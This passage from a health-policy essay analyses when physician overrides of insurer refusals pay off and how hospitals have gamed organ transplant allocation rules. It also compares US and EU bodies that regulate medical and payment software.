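The value of an override depends on how many wrong refusals it corrects and how many sound ones it reverses. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and lets treating physicians override any of the refusals. Physicians correct 80 of the wrong refusals but also reverse 90 of the 900 sound ones.

Let B again be the harm of a wrong refusal and M the harm of a wrong approval. The overrides prevent 80B of harm and cause 90M, so they reduce total harm if B is more than 90/80, or about 1.1, times M. The policy can therefore be worthwhile even though more than half of the overrides in this example are mistakes.

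If physicians abuse the override and reverse 450 of the sound refusals, B must be more than about 5.6 times M (450/80). In general, if a share x of refusals is wrong, and physicians reverse a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the sound ones, B/M must be more than (1 − x)f / (xc).

| Case | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals reversed | Overriding pays if B/M is above |
|---|---|---|---|
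| 10% of refusals wrong, careful use | 80 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10% wrong, abuse | 80 | 450 | 5.6 |
| 13% wrong, careful use | 104 | 87 | 0.8 |
| 13% wrong, abuse | 104 | 435 | 4.2 |

The last two rows use the inspector general's 13% error rate and keep the other rates the same. A carefully used override would then do more good than harm even if a wrong approval did slightly more harm than a wrong refusal. For a patient who needs an urgent operation, B may be fifty times M, and even an abused override is better than none. For a scan that can wait, the two harms may be about equal, and an abused override would be a bad policy. The comparison is harder for opioids because M can include an overdose.

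The table leaves out the time physicians and reviewers spend. It also assumes that refusals would stand without an override. Some physicians would get around them covertly, so part of the 450 may be approvals the insurer was already paying for without knowing it.

### Designing the override

An insurer can choose who may override a decision by comparing the harm from a delay with the harm from a wrong approval. If a delay is dangerous and a wrong approval costs only money, the treating clinician could approve the treatment alone. Medicare's opioid alerts come close to this, since a pharmacist who has called the prescriber can enter an override code without waiting for the plan. If a wrong approval could injure someone, a second clinician with no stake in the payment should also agree. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar division for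 hospitals. Software could schedule follow-up visits under fixed rules, but a physician would have to decide on chemotherapy doses or on withholding urgent care, with a second review if the decision is contested. Nobody has yet tested the whole framework.

An override can also be temporary. A physician might release one week of a drug while the insurer considers the rest. If the approval turns out to be wrong, the insurer has paid for only a week, and the patient doesn't go untreated during a slow review. This works badly for surgery, because an operation can't be provided in part while the insurer decides on the rest.

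The record should keep the original data and the software's output unchanged so that the next doctor can rely on the chart. It should also include the override, with the clinician's name, the time and the reason. A menu of common reasons makes overrides easy to count, but clinicians soon learn which item gets the fastest approval. Pan and colleagues suggest free-text fields where clinicians enter something specific about the patient. One sentence is probably enough, such as "The insurer's risk score counted three surgeons as three separate opioid prescribers." A longer form would bring back the hassle that made covert manipulation attractive.

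The speed of an override matters as much as its fairness. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven days to decide a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours for an urgent one. A standard appeal can take another 30 days, and a patient with a failing heart may die before she wins it. An insurer could promise a decision by a named clinician within one working day and let the treatment go ahead if it misses the deadline. Delays would then cost the insurer money, but it might also rush decisions and refuse more requests.

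Afterwards, independent clinicians should read a random sample of the overrides to see how many sound refusals physicians are reversing, and a random sample of uncontested refusals to see how many wrong ones remain. If one kind of refusal is repeatedly wrong, the insurer should correct the software so that physicians no longer need to override it. If one physician overrides much more often than her colleagues, reviewers should first check whether she has more difficult cases. Pan and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often clinicians bypass the safeguards, which would help to show whether physicians are using the open override instead of covert workarounds.

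Penalties should apply to false reasons, not honest mistakes. In the first example above, 90 of the 170 overrides were wrong, but the policy could still be a good one. If the insurer punished the physicians who made those 90, many of them would stop using the override, and some would go back to choosing phrases to get the decision they want from the software.

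## Organ allocation, where gaming and override have both been tested

American transplant hospitals have worked under a public algorithm for decades, with official ways to request an exception and to bypass the list. The algorithm consists mostly of written formulas that committees agreed on, not machine learning. A heart surgeon can read which treatment moves her patient up the list, while a physician facing an insurer's model has to guess. The transplant system therefore offers no evidence on how often people will attack a model with altered pixels or hidden text. But under either kind of algorithm, a hospital has a reason to give a treatment that raises a patient's priority.

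### The balloon pump and the 2018 heart rule

Until October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, sorted adults waiting for a heart into three tiers, and most of them were in the top tier. The new rule has six statuses. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that it puts much more weight on the kind of mechanical support a patient is on. Stable patients who could live at home with a durable implanted pump lost priority, while patients on temporary support gained it. Temporary support includes ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and the intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates a balloon in the main artery between heartbeats to help a failing heart. A patient who has a balloon pump and meets strict criteria for blood pressure and flow gets status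 2, while a patient with a durable pump generally gets status 4.

The rule uses the device as a sign of how ill the patient is, which works only if doctors choose devices without thinking about the list. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, the computer scientists and heart surgeons Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors do think about the list, a practice they call the "device game". They cite a study by Huckaby and colleagues in which the share of transplant patients who had waited on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% before the rule to 24.9% after it. The study covered transplants between 2013 and 2019, and 8.6% of all its patients had a pump, according to the review *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*. These percentages are consistent only if about 9% of the transplants came after the change, so the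 24.9% describes the rule's first few months.

The increase lasted, though. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports that among high-urgency patients who weren't on ECMO, 12% of those listed from 2014 to 2018 had balloon pumps, compared with 42% of those listed from 2019 to early 2023. Some of this difference is an artefact, because stable patients with durable pumps had left the high-urgency group.

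The timing leaves little doubt that the rule changed what doctors did. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* shows that the use of both balloon pumps and ECMO grew slowly for years, then jumped after the rule change. It is less clear how much of the jump was manipulation. The old rule had its own bias toward durable pumps, giving patients who had them 30 days of top priority. The average wait in the high-urgency group also fell from 71 days to 19, which made a temporary pump a more sensible way to keep someone alive during the wait. Doctors can also insert the balloon through an artery near the shoulder, which lets the patient walk and exercise while waiting.

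The best evidence that priority drove some of the choices comes from patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease, who generally don't benefit much from such devices. The network had created exceptions for them. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most of these patients joined the list at status 4 but tended to be at status 2 by transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps and not the exceptions. If so, some hospitals inserted a pump into a patient's aorta when they could have requested an exception instead.

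The pump can restrict blood flow to the abdominal organs, and bleeding becomes more common the longer it stays in. For a single patient, an earlier heart may well be worth that risk. But priority is relative, so if every hospital inserts pumps, the patients stay in much the same order and all of them have run the risk. If one hospital declines, its patients fall behind others on the waiting list. Doctors have since moved towards a newer device, the Impella 5.5, which creates the same incentive.

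The pumps don't seem to have done widespread harm. In the high-urgency group, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, and three-year survival after transplant hardly changed (86% before, 85% after). However, the group contained different kinds of patients before and after the rule, so these figures can't show that the pumps helped either.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend judging urgency more by measurements that hospitals can't easily change. They also want random audits of device use, with a penalty when a board finds no clinical justification. Hospitals already have to document physiological measurements, but they think this leaves too much room for gaming. Continuous distribution, already used for lungs, is another option. It replaces the tiers with a weighted score, which would remove the sudden jump from status 4 to status 2, but a hospital could still gain from any treatment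 that counts towards the score.

Besides using devices to game the system, hospitals can list patients early to accumulate waiting time. Regulators grade hospitals partly on whether transplanted hearts still work after a year, so hospitals can also time riskier operations around the reporting windows, one of which closes in April. Anagnostides and colleagues found that transplants and acceptance rates rose slightly in May, as they would if hospitals saved riskier operations for the new window. They say that proving the cause would take a more rigorous analysis. About 20% of heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than transplant or death. Hospitals classed more than a third of these as too sick and nearly another third as "Other". Removing a dying patient from the list keeps her death out of the hospital's figures, but many of these patients really were too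 sick for surgery.

### Exceptions for livers and hearts

Before 2002, a liver patient's priority depended partly on how a doctor graded the fluid in her abdomen and her confusion, and on whether she was in intensive care. Two honest doctors could grade her differently, and a hospital could help her by moving her to another ward. The network then adopted the model for end-stage liver disease (MELD), which, as Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020), in *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time*, explain, estimates the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. The original score was

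3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin and creatinine are substances that a healthy liver and healthy kidneys remove from the blood. On a scale from 6 to 40, doubling the creatinine adds 9.57 × ln 2, or about 6.6 points. All three numbers come from a laboratory, so a doctor's impression no longer counts. (One treatment did count. A patient who had dialysis twice in a week received the points for the highest allowed creatinine.)

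MELD underestimates the danger for some patients. A woman with early liver cancer may have a low score because her liver still works well, but the cancer may spread before she reaches the top of the list. Hospitals can apply for exception points for such patients. Durkin and colleagues report that 20 to 25% of liver recipients had exception points for one stage of liver cancer alone.

Exceptions brought judgment back into allocation, and probably led to more exceptions. When a quarter of recipients have extra points, everyone else needs a higher score to compete, so their doctors have more reason to ask for points too. *Fair is fair* describes a steady rise in median scores across regions, and better outcomes for patients with cancer exceptions than for others. It also cites a study of almost 79,000 patients in which exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce,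 so hospitals weren't asking for them only because livers were scarce.

Regional boards used to review the less standard requests, so the criteria a patient faced could depend on where she was listed. In May 2019 a National Liver Review Board replaced them and began to publish detailed guidance. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) cites a two-year monitoring report that found faster decisions and significantly lower approval rates, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. This suggests that the regional boards had approved some requests that patients did not need. But the national board and the guidance were introduced together, and within a year the network had also changed how far livers travel and the pandemic had begun, so it is hard to say how much the board's national scope contributed.

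Regional boards still review exceptions for adult heart patients. A patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital requests it and keeps it until the board decides, and during any appeal. The 2018 rule was meant partly to reduce the need for exceptions, but Ahn and colleagues found that hospitals requested them for 11,508 (38%) of the 30,369 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests.

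Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 of the patients (26.1%) had already received a new heart before their requests arrived. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of them. Of the 86 patients who received hearts at status 2 on requests that were later denied, 43 would otherwise have had status 4, and 24 would have had status 6, the lowest. Ahn and colleagues count more than 11,000 candidates whom the 174 overtook, but each heart could have gone to only one other person, so at most 174 people missed out on a heart.

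The usual argument for reviewing requests afterwards is that very ill patients could die while a board deliberates. Ahn and colleagues reply that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant while their requests were in transit. That figure probably understates the risk of prior review, because these patients already had the higher status and a quarter of them received a heart within days. They would have waited longer under prior review.

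On the other hand, a heart that one patient doesn't get goes to someone else. Ahn and colleagues cite research showing that patients with exceptions are less likely to die waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria. When a board wrongly approves a heart exception, another patient loses a heart, so the harm M of a wrong approval is about as large as the harm B of a wrong refusal. When an insurer wrongly approves a scan, M is mostly money and may be far smaller than B. Prior review is therefore easier to justify for hearts than for scans, especially if requests reach the board in hours instead of days.

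Ahn and colleagues suggest screening requests with a newer risk score, the US-CRS, which relies mainly on five laboratory values. By their description, it also includes durable pumps, ECMO and surgically placed temporary pumps, although they write that it doesn't depend on the choice of therapy. Using the score would remove the reason to insert a balloon pump to gain priority, but might leave a reason to use ECMO.

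### Kidneys that bypass the list

Out-of-sequence allocation is a more drastic override because it leaves patients' priorities unchanged but ignores their order. Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) recover organs from dead donors and offer them to hospitals. For each kidney, a computer ranks the patients, and the OPO makes offers from the top of the list. Each refusal takes time, and the kidney deteriorates on ice. If OPO staff fear that nobody on the list will accept the kidney soon enough, they can offer it to a hospital that often takes difficult kidneys, and that hospital can give it to any of its patients. The staff then enter a bypass code for the patients they skipped.

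It is unclear whether the staff have the authority to allocate organs out of sequence. Anagnostides and colleagues write that official policy allows it when an organ might otherwise go to waste, but OPTN's own page, *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, says that such actions generally don't comply with OPTN policies.

OPOs once rarely allocated organs out of sequence. Anagnostides and colleagues report that for kidneys the rate rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.3% and 15.8%, and *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) gives 22.6% for 2024. Estimates vary partly because some OPOs record a bypass in free text or under another code, a practice that *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation*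 investigated. All the studies show a very large increase.

Two federal policy changes probably contributed. A 2020 Medicare rule made OPOs accountable for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. In 2021, a new kidney policy widened the area that counts as local, which increased the number of offers an OPO had to make. These pressures applied everywhere, but *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* found that rates of out-of-sequence allocation in 2022 and 2023 ranged from 0% at some OPOs to 43% at others. Differences in the kidneys are unlikely to explain all of that variation.

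Yu and colleagues tested the claim that OPOs bypass the list for kidneys that are hard to place. They examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor are usually about equally good, and those placed in order were accepted at a median of ninth place on the list, so most of these donors' kidneys were not hard to place. The first bypass code for the other kidney appeared at a median of 393rd place in 2020, but at 28th by 2024. Only 14% of the bypassed kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first one, although that hospital was the obvious candidate.

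The pairs weren't perfectly matched. About 58% of the bypassed kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein that makes the operation harder, and the data don't record damage that affected only one kidney in a pair. The bypassed kidneys also spent longer on ice (a median of 24.1 hours against 19.4), which doesn't look efficient, though staff may have left the list because the search was already slow.

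*Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the OPOs. The researchers trained models on data from 2022 and 2023 to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused. One model made its prediction when surgeons clamped the donor's blood vessels, before biopsy results were available. Its average predicted risk of non-use was 22% for donors whose kidneys were all allocated in order, 40% for donors with a kidney allocated out of order, and 72% for donors whose kidneys nobody used. The 40% may be too low, because any kidney that would have gone unused without out-of-order allocation appeared in the data as used.

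The bypassed kidneys were harder to place on average, but many were ordinary. Mohan and colleagues found that 41% scored in the better half of the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), the standard measure of quality.

Patients who received a kidney out of sequence were better off in several ways than those who received the same donor's other kidney in sequence. In Yu and colleagues' pairs, 29.1% of the out-of-sequence recipients had private insurance, compared with 23.0% of the in-sequence recipients, and 17.1% had not yet started dialysis, compared with 10.2%. Those already on dialysis had been on it for a median of 2.7 years, compared with 4.7. Black patients received 32.4% of the kidneys placed out of sequence and 40.3% of those placed in sequence. The out-of-sequence kidneys worked about as well as the others, so the patients who received them don't seem to have benefited more.

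Giving a kidney to a less deserving patient is better than throwing it away, so the case for bypassing depends on whether it prevents waste. Mohan and colleagues found that bypassing had no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys used. AOPO, the OPOs' trade association, counted 9,266 kidneys recovered but not transplanted in 2024, up 83% in five years (*The Reality of Kidney Nonuse*, 2025). But waste might have grown faster without bypassing. The national registry, SRTR, lists other possible causes of the growth, including the pandemic and federal ratings that pushed OPOs to recover kidneys from more complicated donors.

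### After federal scrutiny

In February 2025 the health secretary issued a directive on out-of-sequence allocation. OPTN (2025) responded in March with a plan to audit how OPOs used the bypass codes and to revise its policies on offers. By May HRSA (2025), which oversees the network, cited early data showing better compliance. In August the health department announced a public dashboard. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives the department's figure for out-of-sequence allocation across all organs in June as 15.2%. Anagnostides and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

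Much of the fall in bypasses happened while the network was still working on new policies, so scrutiny alone seems to have had a large effect. The fall also suggests that OPOs could have managed with fewer bypasses all along, unless it led to more wasted organs.

Some of the recorded fall may not be real. In a December letter, HRSA (2025) objected to a kind of "open offer" in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The OPO typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the record shows an ordinary refusal and hides the override. HRSA acknowledged that the practice was meant to speed up transplants but said that the altered data misrepresent what happened. If the practice spread as scrutiny grew, the measured rate would have fallen further than the real one.

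It is too early to tell whether more organs have gone to waste. In 2025 the number of deceased donors fell for the first time in over a decade, but The Independent's *Medicare proposes new transplant system rules* reports that total transplants rose from 48,150 to just over 49,000. A sharp rise in waste would probably have pulled the total down. But the total includes organs from living donors, so waste could still have risen modestly.

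OPOs still have strong reasons to place every organ they can. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule keeps the performance ratings and is expected to open 35 service areas to competition. CMS had also proposed defining a "medically complex" organ, but dropped the definition partly because there was no consensus on what the term means.

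### Fixed triggers and national review

That lack of consensus makes it harder to replace the staff's discretion with a fixed rule. Anagnostides and colleagues propose that an OPO should depart from the list only when strict conditions are met, such as a set time on ice combined with other factors. It would then offer the organ to every hospital within a certain distance instead of choosing one. An auditor could easily check whether an OPO had followed such a rule, but the rule would also have to identify which kidneys should be offered this way.

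The network has considered a faster route for kidneys with a KDPI of 75% or more (higher is worse). Guan and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with KDPI failed to increase the use of kidneys. In their model, a low-KDPI kidney that many hospitals had refused was about as likely to go unused as a high-KDPI kidney with few refusals. The number of hospitals that had turned a kidney down for more than five patients at once was among the model's most informative inputs.

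However, hospitals control their own refusals. If enough refusals triggered an open offer, a hospital that wanted a kidney for a patient far down the list could refuse it for all its patients above her, help push it past the threshold and then accept it. If the trigger were a time limit, an OPO could reach it by working slowly. A fixed trigger would therefore need the same random audits as any other rule that people can game.

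The threshold should also be high. Suppose that bypassing the list cuts a kidney's risk of going unused by a quarter. Of 100 kidneys with a 72% risk, 28 would be used if offered through the list and 46 if the list were bypassed. Eighteen more people would get a kidney, but up to 28 would lose the one they were due. Of 100 kidneys with a 22% risk, bypassing the list would lead to five or six more being used, while up to 78 people would lose the one they were due.

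Much of the unfairness arises after the staff depart from the ranked list, when the hospital chooses among its own patients. A rule could let the staff, who know most about the kidney, judge when it is at risk of going unused, but require the hospital that accepts it to give it to its highest-ranked suitable patient. Kidneys would still be placed almost as quickly, with much less opportunity for favouritism.

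A doctor who thinks the heart rule is wrong about her patient can usually say so openly, because the regional boards approve almost every exception request and the higher status takes effect immediately. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians see using devices to raise a patient's status as a safety valve, since the six statuses miss things that an experienced doctor notices. That argument is less persuasive when doctors can request an exception instead.

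Merging those boards into a national one might change little by itself, because regional approval rates for heart exceptions range only from 94.5% to 97.9%. Hospitals differ far more in how often they request exceptions, from none of their candidates to all of them. The liver board used written guidance and reviewed requests before granting them, and a national heart board would probably need to do both to have a similar effect. For children's hearts, Ahn and colleagues report that a national board was associated with less variation between hospitals.

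National control can also override people who know an organ better. In a February 2026 letter to HRSA about its lung policy, a group of patient organisations complained that the unanimous recommendations of the network's expert lung committee appeared to have been overruled (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). They also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. A national body can see that one OPO bypasses the list for 43% of its kidneys while another never does, but it may still need specialists in each organ to judge which is making the mistake.

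## Choosing the institution that draws the line

One national network writes the organ allocation rules for every hospital, but no single body sets the rules for insurers' models, coding software and diagnostic tools. Several institutions each have some power over these, and most got that power for another purpose, such as keeping pacemakers safe or keeping insurers solvent.

### Powers in the United States

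| Body | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Keep an unsafe or insecure medical device off the market | Billing software, and much of the software that advises clinicians |
| CMS | Set Medicare's coverage and payment rules and penalise plans that break them | Most job-based insurance |
| Health department's inspector general | Audit and fine providers, and bar them from federal programmes | Conduct that affects only private insurers |
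| Justice Department | Prosecute fraud and sue over false claims for federal money | True codes that the payment rules allow |
| State legislatures and insurance departments | Write rules for insurers, examine their records and fine them | Employers that pay medical bills themselves, and most Medicare Advantage decisions |
| State medical boards | Suspend or revoke a physician's licence | Hospitals, insurers and software companies |
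| Hospitals | Choose software, set coding policy and discipline staff | Insurers' models |
| Insurers | Change their own models, payment rules and contracts | Devices and records software that others own |
| Courts | Interpret laws and contracts and award damages | Disputes that nobody brings |

FDA's powers don't cover most payment software. In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists administrative software among them. The statute, as quoted on the *Step 2* page of FDA's online guide for developers, excludes software for "administrative support of a health care facility", including claims, billing and "determination of health benefit eligibility". A hospital's coding software therefore probably isn't a device. An insurer isn't a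 health care facility, so the exclusion may not cover its claims model. But the model may not be a device anyway, because it is meant to decide payment, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

Software that advises clinicians can also fall outside device law if it meets four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must make recommendations to health professionals, not patients. It must also let them review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review for urgent decisions. It therefore won't enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard measurements,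 but it will if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation concerns what the developer intends, not what clinicians do. A physician can have a full explanation and still follow bad advice. FDA also recommends that the software warn clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Such a warning would help with a damaged file but not with "lumbago", which is a normal chart entry.

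FDA loosened these rules in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, such as one particular antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. (The edition of the decision-support guidance that FDA issued on 29 January still refers readers to it.)

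The health secretary can bring some excluded software back under device law. According to *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices*, this requires public comment and a finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The power covers health records and decision support but not administrative software, so Congress would have to act if billing software turned out to be dangerous.

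Security duties depend on the same definition of a device. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) traces them to section 524B of the device statute, added by Congress in December 2022. A company seeking to market a device that can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* notes that failing to comply is a prohibited act, though FDA's guidance on how to comply is only advice.

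That advice, in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes testing the device with malformed and unexpected inputs and hiring experts to try to break in. FDA also explains that a developer may reasonably leave an unlikely bug alone, but may have to fix it if somebody could exploit it. A photograph with imperceptible noise is a well-formed file, so a manufacturer could run the usual tests and miss the problem. FDA mentions "abuse or misuse cases", which could cover such a photograph, but Abtahi and colleagues write that regulators rarely mandate adversarial testing of medical AI.

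State insurance departments can examine insurers' AI models more easily than FDA can. About half of the states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin that calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI and to produce it when regulators ask. The bulletin is meant to protect consumers from insurers. A department could use it to find out whether an insurer's AI is easy to manipulate, but the bulletin wouldn't give the department any power over a hospital that was manipulating the AI.

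### European rules

The European Union's AI Act covers both overriding AI systems and manipulating them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and it explicitly lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

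Article 26 gives hospitals separate duties, which Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) turn into a ten-step guide in *The EU AI Act*. A hospital must keep logs, check that the data it feeds in are representative, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Authority matters because a clinician who may only comment on an output can't override it. Breaching the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a study the paper cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

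They will have more time than the guide assumed. An amending regulation, which National Law Review dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because, according to Freshfields, the technical standards developers need were not going to be ready. Stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment has until 2 August 2028. Until then, the main law for such devices is the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to manage risks, including risks to information security, but doesn't mention adversarial examples.

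The duties themselves may also change. The data chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects patients well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements. A December 2025 proposal would go further by making the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The medical technology chapter of the Mondaq outlook adds that the proposal would put some software in lower risk classes. If a program fell into the lowest class, which generally needs no outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties would normally stop applying to it.

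The Act's coverage of a payer's model depends on who runs it. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance. A public insurer's approval model could therefore be high-risk, but a private insurer's model for reviewing claims isn't clearly on the list.

### Manipulation that no authority covers

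Suppose a hospital's software searches every chart for true diagnoses that raise payment, and a private insurer's model approves the resulting claims. FDA probably regulates neither program. The False Claims Act applies only to false claims for federal money. The state insurance department supervises the insurer, which is the target, but not the hospital. A medical board would find the charts accurate. In Europe, even if the insurer's model counted as high-risk, the hospital's billing staff would hardly count as unauthorised third parties, and a selection of true facts is not obviously an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

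So the insurer has to respond by itself, through its model, its prices or its contract with the hospital. It may also struggle to detect the manipulation. Abtahi and colleagues argue that American and European privacy laws can limit how investigators compare records across institutions, which they need to do to detect coordinated tampering. They were writing about poisoned training data, but an insurer checking whether one hospital's coding is unusual faces a similar problem, since it sees only its own members' claims.

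A general-purpose chatbot escapes regulation for a different reason. The definition of a medical device depends on the product's intended purpose. The FDA regards software that makes medical recommendations to patients as a device, so a company that sold a chatbot to advise pregnant women on nausea drugs would have to follow the device rules. But the maker of a general chatbot can say its product has no medical purpose, even if many patients use it for medical advice.

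### Comparing the candidates on six criteria

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and new laws could change several of them.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the patient | Technical skill | Conflict of interest | Power to sanction | Speed | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | High | Low | Moderate, since she may be paid for the treatment | None | Immediate | Through her licence |
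| Hospital | High | Mixed | High, since it gains from payment | Over its own staff | Days | Low |
| Insurer | From records | High for its own model | High, since it saves by refusing | Can refuse payment and end contracts | Seconds to weeks | Low, except through regulators |
| Public regulator | None | High in places | Lower, but open to lobbying | High | Months to years | High |
| Independent reviewer | From records | Clinical more than technical | Low if neither side chooses or pays it | Can only reverse a decision | Days to weeks | Low |
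| Prosecutors and courts | From evidence | Through experts | Low | Highest | Years | High |

A reviewer who knows a patient only from records can badly misjudge the patient's condition. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a man who lost a leg to cancer and whose insurer, UnitedHealthcare, refused to pay for rehabilitation. By his daughter's account, one reason it gave was that he had made enough "progress". He had learned to hop on one leg from his hospital bed to a chair. The insurer's side is missing, but anyone who had seen him hop would probably have judged his progress differently.

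Knowing the patient doesn't help a physician see that a model is failing. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a sepsis model in use at hospitals that had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outsiders tested it. This means it would score a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clinicians' own skills may also decline as they use AI. In one study the review describes, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if AI use did cause it, physicians will become a weaker check on the software the longer they use it.

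Institutions other than insurers also have conflicts of interest. Four organisations jointly maintain the official guidelines for American diagnosis codes, and one of them is the American Hospital Association, whose members' payments depend on those codes. Independent reviewers can have conflicts too. When a patient in an employer-funded plan appeals a refusal to an outside review organisation, the plan pays that organisation, although the plan must rotate cases among several.

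Regulators are slow mainly when they make binding rules. The FDA replaced its nonbinding decision-support guidance 23 days after issuing it. Prosecutors are even slower than regulators. The settlement with Kaiser's affiliates came more than seven years after the alleged conduct ended.

### Who wants the decision, and why

Physicians' organizations want the treating doctor's judgement to carry more weight, and their best argument is that this doctor knows the patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) supports the case with surveys. In one that Common Dreams cites, only 16% of physicians who spoke to an insurer's reviewing "peer" said the reviewer was often or always qualified, and 79% said that prior authorization leads patients to abandon recommended treatment. Physicians were describing a process they dislike, so the figures may somewhat overstate its problems. The AMA does accept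 review by others. In 2023 it called for reviewers to be clinicians with relevant expertise and no incentive to deny care. That would address the complaint about unqualified peers but would still leave someone other than the treating physician in charge.

Insurers want to keep the decision and let patients appeal. In June 2025 AHIP announced that dozens of insurers had pledged to continue having medical professionals review every request refused on clinical grounds and, from 2027, to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time. The best argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to consider the people who pay premiums, and a physician treating one patient has no duty to represent them. The insurer also owns the model and can fix a weakness faster than any regulator could order it to.

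Appeals are the weak point. A former chief medical officer of UnitedHealthcare estimated that UnitedHealthcare and Humana save at least $100 million a year on Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appeals. Some of those refusals were surely justified, but the insurer saves the money either way, so it has little reason to find out which. Appeals could also become less independent. Health Care Uncovered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarises a white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy's education fund about patent filings from UnitedHealth's subsidiaries. The filings describe software that could write a request, decide it, appeal the refusal and review the appeal. As the white paper acknowledges, a patent doesn't show that a company uses the technology.

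A public regulator could set one standard for everybody and require tests before a product harms anyone. European lawmakers chose this approach, and Abtahi and colleagues want adversarial testing and stronger governance for medical AI. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, objects less to regulation than to the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. Its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that medical technologies remain subject to both, and that the delay to 2028 was one of its key recommendations. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reports that a group of countries led by Germany wanted existing product law alone to govern AI in products such as medical devices, but won this only for machinery.

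Strict rules can also deprive patients of useful software. The Dutch ICT&health article *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* reports that OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool reportedly used by 42% of American doctors, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company says it can't realistically meet the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties did not yet apply in April, so the company may have had other reasons to leave, or may have decided preparing for them was not worthwhile.

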